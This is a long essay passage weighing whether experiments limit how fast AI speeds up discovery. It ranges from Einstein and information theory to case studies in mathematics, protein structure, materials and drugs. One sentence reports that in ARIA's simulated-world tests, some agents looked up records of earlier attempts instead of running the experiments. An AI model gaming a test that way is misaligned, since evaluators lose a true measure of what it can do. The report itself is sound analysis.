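In the other essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein found general relativity with almost no new data. Einstein believed that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He looked for the simplest theory with this and a few other properties, and it turned out to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein could do this because he had studied the laws physicists already knew, noticed what they had in common, and used that to predict the next one.

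Those laws summarised a great many experiments. Maxwell's equations, which Einstein relied on for his earlier theory of special relativity, condensed decades of laboratory work on electricity and magnetism. Experimenters had also shown very precisely that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, which is why gravity resembles acceleration. Einstein needed few new observations partly because other people had already made the right ones.

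Einstein also made mistakes, although Yudkowsky writes that he completed the whole chain of reasoning without an error that needed further evidence to correct. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by only about half the amount his finished theory gives. In 1913 he published a version of the theory that accounted for less than half of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning it. Astronomers had measured the orbit long before, so he could check this version without waiting for new observations.

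In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted, about a two-thousandth of a degree. He had reached the right theory before these measurements were made. Yudkowsky himself thinks the measurements were too imprecise to be reliable and favoured Einstein largely by luck. He also cautions that we remember the people who reasoned from scanty evidence and succeeded, which makes such reasoning look more successful than it was.

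### Counting the tests

According to information theory, a test with two possible results yields at most one bit of information, and it yields a full bit only if both results are equally likely beforehand. Ten tests that each yield a full bit are enough to find the lowest dose that works among 1,024 equally likely candidates.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 water samples and knows that exactly one contains a dangerous bacterium. If the staff test the samples one at a time, they will need about 512 tests on average. If they instead mix a little water from half the samples and test the mixture, they learn which half contains the bacterium. They can then repeat this with the remaining half, and find the sample in ten tests. This fifty-fold saving is close to what Anissimov had in mind.

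The saving depends on being able to test half the remaining samples together. If mixing dilutes the bacteria too much to detect, the staff have to test each sample separately, and the first test yields only about 0.011 bits on average because the result will almost certainly be negative. A perfect reasoner would then also need about 512 tests, unless it had reason to suspect particular samples. Background knowledge is therefore most valuable when each experiment yields little information. If old records narrowed the search to 16 samples, for example, the reasoner would need only about eight tests.

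In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that singling out the right answer from 100 million alternatives takes at least 27 bits of evidence, whether the thinker reasons explicitly or has a sudden hunch. This supports his view that Einstein was entitled to be confident. It also supports premise 4, because the evidence has to come from observation at some point.

Statisticians have a standard way to choose between experiments, called expected information gain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by Lindley. It is

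expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the experiment,

where the average covers all the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Picking the experiment with the highest score is not always the best policy over a series, as *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. A biologist who spends a month checking that a new probe works learns nothing about the disease that month, but she may need the probe for every later experiment.

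People may be less wasteful than Yudkowsky supposes. They tend to run tests that they expect to come out positive if their idea is right, and psychologists long treated this habit as a bias. Navarro and Perfors (2011) showed in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories and the positive test strategy* that this habit is close to the best strategy when each possible rule applies to only a small share of cases.

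The one-bit limit applies only to tests with two possible results. A measurement with 1,024 distinguishable results can yield ten bits, and a DNA sequencer produces billions of bits in a day. A better instrument can therefore save far more experiments than better-chosen yes-or-no tests can, but somebody has to build the instrument first.

### What noise costs

Real tests sometimes give wrong results, which quickly raises the number of tests needed. The table gives the approximate minimum number needed to reliably find the right one of 1,024 possibilities, if each test splits them as well as possible.

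| Share of tests that give the wrong answer | Most information per test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

In the bottom row, even an ideal reasoner with ideal mixtures needs hundreds of tests, because each result is only slightly more informative than a coin toss.

Measurements of quantities have a similar limit. The standard error, which indicates how far an average is likely to be from the truth, is

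standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n,

where n is the number of independent measurements. Suppose a drug's effect on blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 units. With 100 patients the standard error of the average effect is 1 unit, with 400 it is 0.5, and with 10,000 it is 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many patients, however clever the analyst.

A careless analyst can do worse than this. If the effects follow a bell curve, estimating the average from the median (the middle patient's result) takes about 57% more patients than using the mean for an equally precise estimate. No other method can improve on the mean in the same way, because the mean already uses all the information these measurements contain about the average.

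A better thinker can help by finding out why the measurements vary. If researchers discover that taking readings at the same time of day halves the standard deviation, they need only a quarter as many patients. Discoveries like that could make many trials much smaller. The square-root rule still applies to the remaining variation, and in medicine a lot of that comes from differences between people that nobody yet understands.

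### Theories that fit the same data

More data of the same kind may not help. Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the existing evidence fits it and at least one rival equally well. Choosing between them then requires a new observation for which they predict different results.

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal lists other explanations for the falling apple that the webcam shows. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The idea that masses attract one another seems less plausible than either, because two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. They do attract, but a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than another apple half a metre away pulls it.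 When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, he needed 160-kilogram weights, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Titotal also admits that the apple in the post was computer-animated, so the correct theory of that apple involves no gravity.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think it fairly likely. A mind that had worked through a lot of mathematics might well have the right theory somewhere on its list after three frames. One commenter argues that general relativity might even rank highly, because it is compact as an equation, though hard to calculate with. But a theory on a long list is of little use until an observation moves it to the top, and titotal's main point is that watching more apples fall would not do that, since by the twentieth frame the AI would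 already know nearly everything the next two thousand could show.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) makes the difference between these two kinds of knowledge exact by splitting the expected information from an experiment into information about which type of theory is right and information about the numbers within that theory. Timing more falling apples gives a more precise figure for how fast things fall, but does almost nothing to decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

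Underdetermination can lead even a first-rate thinker astray, as it did when Urbain Le Verrier studied Mercury. In 1846 the astronomer had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, which he sent to Berlin. Observers there found Neptune the same night they began looking, within about one degree of his prediction. In 1859 he found that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off and proposed an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, even closer to the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, and several reported seeing it. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

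Le Verrier had good reasons for both guesses, and the second was natural after the first succeeded. A hidden planet and a new law of gravity could each account for Mercury's orbit, so he could not have worked out which was right by thinking more about that orbit. An AI might have considered a new law much sooner than people did, but it would still have needed telescopes to rule out the planet.

### How much data neural networks need

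Neural networks are the best available evidence on how much a machine can get out of data. When developers train a language model, its prediction errors fall in a regular way as they add text, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits this finding to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and credits Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 with showing that developers should increase the model and the data together. Hoffmann's version of the scaling law is

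L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, in the training data. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28. At that value, halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 12 times as much text, halving it twice takes about 140 times as much, and halving it three times takes about 1,700 times as much. When averaging noisy measurements, halving the error takes only four times as many measurements. But the loss, like a chess rating, is just one scale, and a small fall in it can go with a large gain in what a model can do.

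*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an online essay by a computational neuroscientist, uses this pattern to argue that AI will soon run short of data and have to gather new knowledge slowly, by testing hypotheses in the real world. Commenters replied that a scaling law describes only one way of training a network, and that people learn from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large models on trillions of tokens. The neuroscientist answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. That is possible, but evolution could pass on only what fits in a genome, so the example still suggests that much better ways of learning exist.

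Some methods for learning more from the same data already exist. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well developers could train models on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. They estimated that they could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data by training on the text repeatedly, using much larger models with safeguards against memorisation, and averaging the predictions of several models. On mathematical text, the saving was 17.5-fold. This is a small-scale version of what Yudkowsky describes, since the models learned more from each page by doing more computation.

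Extra computation can make up for missing data only up to a point. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs limited by computing power from those limited by data or model size. Once a run is short of data, more computing adds little. If β is 0.28, even a fivefold saving in data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by only about 37%.

Training by trial and error can require especially large amounts of experience. A model that writes a long computer program and is told only whether it works gets at most one bit of feedback. If its programs work 1% of the time, it gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, and most attempts teach it almost nothing. This method is practical when a computer can check millions of attempts cheaply, but a laboratory could not run millions of drug trials to train a model.

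One could test Yudkowsky's claim directly by training a model only on text from before a great discovery and seeing whether it made the discovery itself. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose assessing AI systems on whether they can rediscover known breakthroughs. Several groups have trained models from scratch on old books and newspapers because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to forget later physics does not reliably remove that knowledge. *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, so its training data does not include special relativity.

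These models are too weak for a fair test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that even the largest models it tested could correctly recall only a modest fraction of events from before their cut-off dates. If one of them failed to discover relativity, the most likely reason would be its limited ability, so we would learn little about whether the evidence available in 1905 was sufficient.

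Some researchers doubt that more capable language models would pass either. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the models lack a way to generate new explanations when data are scarce. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and give only a question mark for AI's contribution to the last. They also note that AI's most prominent successes in physics have shifted from finding equations to prediction without explanation. That could change quickly, but a system that only predicts would not have shown Le Verrier that the planet he was looking for did not exist.

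### How well AI systems choose experiments

Recent studies have tested whether language models choose informative experiments and respond to the results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) asked models to find genes that affect a particular process in human cells. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 genes and then saw their results from existing laboratory data. In some runs, the researchers secretly shuffled the results so that they were useless.

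The shuffling made almost no difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59 relevant genes with real results and 58 with shuffled ones. Random picks would have found about 23. Claude's picks were therefore much better than chance, presumably because of the papers in its training data, but it was not learning from the experiments. A standard statistical method that did use the results found 148 genes on that dataset, but on another it found only 23, while Claude found 79.

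In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as the claim that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that each hypothesis was true. They responded to evidence, and about three times out of four they gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. But their probabilities were so far off that, on the usual measure of accuracy, they did no better than if they had answered 50% every time. They also changed their estimates by more than the evidence justified.

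Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Ibis0, partly by rewarding it for accurate probabilities on tens of thousands of hypotheses that biologists had already tested. They used Ibis0 to calculate the expected information gain of each available experiment. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits when the researchers asked a model to choose directly and 0.023 bits for a random choice. Ibis0 had no advantage when asked to choose directly, so the improvement came from combining good probabilities with an explicit calculation.

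By this measure, the best method learned nearly seven times as much from its first experiment as random choice did. Its advantage over a whole series was much smaller. It needed about 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same confidence in the right answer, and it did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5. If each experiment can start only after the previous one finishes, that makes research about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, far less than Anissimov's hundredfold speedup.

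Part of the reason is that Igoe and colleagues offered the models only 16 experiments at a time and always left out the one that would have tested the hypothesis directly. A scientist could often run that experiment, or design a better one that wasn't on the list. The comparison also used a version of Ibis0 to measure how much information each method gained, which may have favoured the methods that used Ibis0 to choose experiments.

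ARIA, a British government research agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules to test AI systems on problems with no published answers to remember. It wants to find out whether the systems can work out new laws of nature or only rearrange what they have seen (*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes*, 2026). In early runs, ARIA reports, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

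Igoe and colleagues also trained a version of Ibis0 on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its probabilities remained well calibrated, meaning that hypotheses it rated 70% likely proved true about 70% of the time. But it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, because that still required data about the particular genes and cells involved.

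## How AI has changed the pace of discovery in mathematics, biology and materials

If experiments set the pace of learning, AI should most speed up the fields that need the fewest new experiments. Mathematicians need almost none. Biologists who study the shapes of proteins can draw on half a century of experiments, chemists have to make a material before they know whether it is useful, and drug companies have to wait to see how patients respond. Researchers have used AI in all of these fields for several years, so comparing them gives a rough test of premises 3 and 4.

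### Mathematics

OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom, who lists the problems on his website, had missed. Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". The solutions were useful to him, but they added nothing to what mathematicians collectively knew.

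Within a year, AI systems were producing new proofs in bulk. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems set by experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert reviewers. By August, the company had partly addressed this difficulty. Its next model solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, then rewrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contain no instances of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, though people helped write them up.

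A much bigger result followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a case in which a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force develops a singularity. The agents took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write the proof in Lean and check it.

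The proof required no experiments on fluids, because the question is about the equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that the proof has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules and can't become infinitely fast.

The 88 hours also exclude years of human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that contains a singularity. Martínez-Zoroa began this work in a 2021 dissertation. Their method still required a force too irregular to meet the Clay Institute's conditions, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents to the problem when it looked promising and passing the best ideas from one group of agents to another.

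Credit for the last step is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI, including OpenAI's models, to solve related problems, and allege that OpenAI drew on their work. OpenAI denies seeing any of that work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Once Lean has verified a proof, people only need to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, which is much less work than reading the proof. Even so, the Clay Institute says only that the problem has "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. TVP World reports that the institute won't consider paying a prize until a solution has been published, scrutinized for at least two years and broadly accepted.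 OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The collection solves none of the five remaining Millennium Prize problems.

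The three-hour figure covers only the successes. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, about eleven for each family of results. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each family took about 32 hours of computing, which is still very little for a research result.

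Checking has been slower. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative admitted that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

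People also have trouble reading AI-written proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". An unreadable proof can still be correct, and another AI system may be able to build on it. But mathematicians often learn more from a proof's method than from knowing that a statement is true, and they can't learn the method from a proof they don't understand.

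These counts are a poor measure of how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving, for the same reason that counts of papers are a poor measure of scientific progress. The problems were so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model generated many of them itself, Infobae reports. A system that generates its own problems will tend to produce ones it can solve. The ten problems from August and the Navier–Stokes result are better evidence, because people had chosen those problems long before and failed to solve them. AI has clearly made discovery much faster on precisely stated problems of this kind.

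### Protein structure

In 2008, Kelly mocked a scenario in which a superhuman AI cracked "the protein folding problem for artificial proteins" within a few hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence from DNA cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years. They had been trying for decades to predict shapes from sequences.

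In 2020, AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, came close to solving the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. In a contest using proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, its median score was 92.4, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had worked out in half a century. The predictions vary in quality, and AlphaFold estimates the reliability of each part of a predicted shape.

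Computing the shape of a typical protein takes minutes. The problem turned out to need almost no experiments, although it had seemed to need a slow one for each protein. Anyone who believed in Kelly's scenario can cite this as support.

Kelly's supporters can answer that the experiments had already happened. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971. The archive's American managers have estimated that repeating the work would cost about $100,000 per structure, which comes to $17 billion for the training data. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two parts of a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. Even the contest depended on experiments to establish which predictions were right.

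Both sides are right about what happened but would disagree about whether a better thinker could have done it sooner. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) supplied some evidence in *OpenFold*, their account of rebuilding AlphaFold as open software. They retrained their version on 10,000 protein chains, about 7.6% of the usual number. Its score on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1 passed 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 when trained on all the data.

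The archive already held more than 10,000 structures by about 2000, so when Kelly wrote his essay, biologists probably had enough structures to solve much of the problem but lacked the method and the computing power. This counts against him, because he used the scenario as an example of thinking going further than the data could support. But Ahdritz and colleagues kept the comparisons with related proteins, and the protein sequence databases behind them grew enormously after 2008. An AI in 2008 would therefore have had a harder time than their experiment suggests.

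The AI in the scenario also had to design artificial proteins to do a particular job. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, which is only part of that task. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a test in which the company's models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

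If 20% of protein designs for a target work, a laboratory that makes ten has about an 89% chance of getting at least one that works, so it will probably need only one round of testing. For a target where nothing works, ten designs or a hundred will probably all fail, and biologists have to find out why. They can learn which kind of target they have only by making the proteins. The scenario's courier delivery of synthetic proteins is now routine, but its self-assembling factory is still fictional.

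### An enzyme system in a virus

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that began with existing data and later needed several new experiments. Its staff asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collecting more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, picking out about 3,500 candidate systems and examining 20 closely. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert would need weeks or even months to do this.

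One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the system, which the company calls ART, as an autonomous discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

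Human scientists then tested it. They first looked at another group's experimental data, published in 2022, which showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during infection. They also put the repeats into ordinary laboratory bacteria and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Nobody knows what the system does, much as biologists in 1987 did not know what CRISPR did.

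How much of the discovery was new is also disputed. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one virus and the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a second gene. A group at the University of Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude, and that one member says Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

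*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues from the agents' transcripts that Claude found the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. Transcripts can show what an agent did during a search, but not whether something in the model's training had made it more likely to look there. Anthropic repeated the search ten times and never found the repeats again, according to Infobae's *Claude halló un sistema enzimático parecido a CRISPR* (2026). This slightly supports the company's case that the discovery was independent, since a model that had learned the answer from somebody's conversations would probably have returned to it more often.

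The failed repeats also affect the estimate of speed. One success in eleven searches of 21 hours each would mean about ten days of searching per discovery, if the first success wasn't a fluke. That is still quick, but comparing either 21 hours or ten days with the Copenhagen group's four years would be misleading. Anthropic has only spotted a pattern and confirmed that it produces RNA, and most of the work of finding out what a biological system does comes after that. The case fits the prediction well so far, because AI sped up the part that used existing data and the remaining questions need laboratory work.

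### Materials and automated laboratories

Materials science depends more on new experiments, though many of them are quick. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Amil Merchant and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to propose 2.2 million new crystals, of which the 381,000 most stable made the final list. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. The company described the result as equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge.

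The main check was another calculation, which used quantum mechanics to estimate whether a crystal would hold together or break down into other substances. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. This is good evidence that the method can work, but those crystals are only a tiny share of the list. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined a sample and reported in 2024 that they found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were slight variations on known crystals, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

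A stable crystal is a useful material only if it can also conduct, store charge, resist heat or do some other job, and if someone can make it. People would probably not have spent 800 years writing the list, because most entries don't answer a question anybody had, though 800 years may be a fair estimate of how long it would have taken them at their previous rate.

The A-Lab, a robotic system at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted materials. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The system tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced the intended compound.

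Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted. For example, a calculation might put iron and manganese atoms in separate, regular positions, but in a real sample they may mix at random. The two versions can look very similar under X-rays, and the mixed one may have been in the literature for decades. The Berkeley team defended its central claim, that a robot could plan and carry out the syntheses by itself.

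Robots have increased the rate of experiments. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. It completed 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for producing protein without living cells. An automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%.

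In all these searches, the researchers could list the possible ingredients and quantities in advance, which is when running many experiments at once helps most. They could also easily measure the outcome, such as the amount of hydrogen or protein produced. The A-Lab could run experiments quickly too, but its results were much harder to interpret, so waiting time was not its main problem.

There is no reliable figure for how much AI has sped up materials research as a whole. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported in a paper that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents after they began using an AI tool. People accepted these figures for a few months, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion.

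### Drugs

Drug research is an older test of whether faster tools lead to faster discovery. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

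Over much of the same period, the industry's tools improved greatly. The number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a large collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. From these figures alone, one would have expected drug discovery to boom.

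Slow experiments explain only part of this. Scannell and colleagues blamed increasingly cautious regulators, companies that had grown careless with money, and too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds. They also described a "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on the best old ones, which remain available as cheap generics, much as a new band would struggle if everyone could get the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them. This is another example of premise 2. Eroom's law also measures money rather than time, and it counts a cure and a minor improvement as one drug each.

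Scannell and Jim Bosley added an explanation in 2016 that matters more for AI. Companies choose drugs by testing them on cells and animals, but these tests often predict patients' responses poorly. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between test results and patients' results by just 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If a test selects the wrong compounds, running it faster mostly produces more failures. An AI that only proposed more molecules would have the same problem, but one that predicted patients' responses better could make a big difference.

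The fall appears to have stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had stopped falling and then partly recovered by 2018. They attributed most of this to better information about the causes of disease, particularly from human genetics, and to companies abandoning doubtful drugs earlier. American regulators approved roughly 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year between 2018 and 2025. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases or narrow groups of patients, for which companies can often run smaller trials, so twice as many approvals need not mean twice the benefit. Still, cheap sequencing seems to have improved drug development, a decade or more after it arrived.

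This recovery began too early for AI-designed drugs to have caused it. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) collected the results of trials of drugs that companies had discovered with AI:

| Stage of testing | Question it mainly answers | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | Roughly 30–40% |

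A critic like Kelly would expect this pattern. Chemists already know a great deal about what makes a molecule toxic or hard to absorb, so an AI system has plenty to learn from. But often nobody knows whether blocking a particular protein will help people with a disease until somebody tries it. However, the sample is only ten drugs, and four successes would not be surprising if the true phase 2 success rate were anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

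The best-known drug in this group is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. A trial of 71 patients in China was published in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and only 18 patients took the highest dose, so larger trials will have to confirm the benefit.

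Insilico says it went from choosing the protein to naming a molecule for further development in 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. If a drug normally takes 12 years from start to finish, saving two and a half years makes the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. The speed-up formula gives this kind of limit when trials take up most of the time.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Chemists at the American companies Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and some machine learning. In December 2025 Takeda, which had bought the drug, announced that the pill had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval. But doctors already knew that blocking the protein it targets treats psoriasis, because in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that blocks the same protein. Computers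 were well suited to the designers' task, which was to find a better molecule for a known purpose.

Recursion, another American company, took on a harder problem, using AI to analyse cell images in search of a treatment for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. An early trial gave encouraging signs, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. By the end of that year, regulators had not approved any drug for which AI had chosen both the target and the molecule.

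### Experiments, checking and data

Across these fields, AI has speeded up discovery most in mathematics, a great deal in predicting protein shapes, and much less in getting drugs to patients. The order is roughly what premises 3 and 4 predict. Unfortunately, at least two other explanations predict almost the same order:

| Field | New experiments needed | How soon researchers can check an answer | Data that already exist |
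|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | Hours, once the proof is in Lean | A vast literature, plus proofs that a model writes and a computer checks |
| Protein structure | Few | At once for contest proteins, otherwise months | About 170,000 structures |
| Materials | At least one per material | Days to make a sample, sometimes far longer to agree on what it is | Tens of thousands of stable crystals |
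| Drugs | Years of trials for each drug | Years | Trials of a few thousand drugs, many of them unpublished |

Quick checks also make training by trial and error practical, which gives a model more to learn from. Fields that need few new experiments tend to have quick checks and plentiful data, so comparing four fields is a poor way to distinguish the three explanations. Distinguishing them requires cases where a field has some of these features but not others.

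Ease of checking explains AI's uneven progress across fields better than the absence of experiments does. Mathematicians needed no more experiments in 2020 than in 2026, yet language models in 2020 could barely do school arithmetic. Fast progress began only when the models became capable enough, and automatic checking helped them get there. Philosophers don't need experiments either, so if waiting for experiments were all that held AI back, philosophy should have changed about as much as mathematics. But philosophy has no equivalent of Lean, and nobody has announced results there comparable to the 372 families of solved problems in mathematics.

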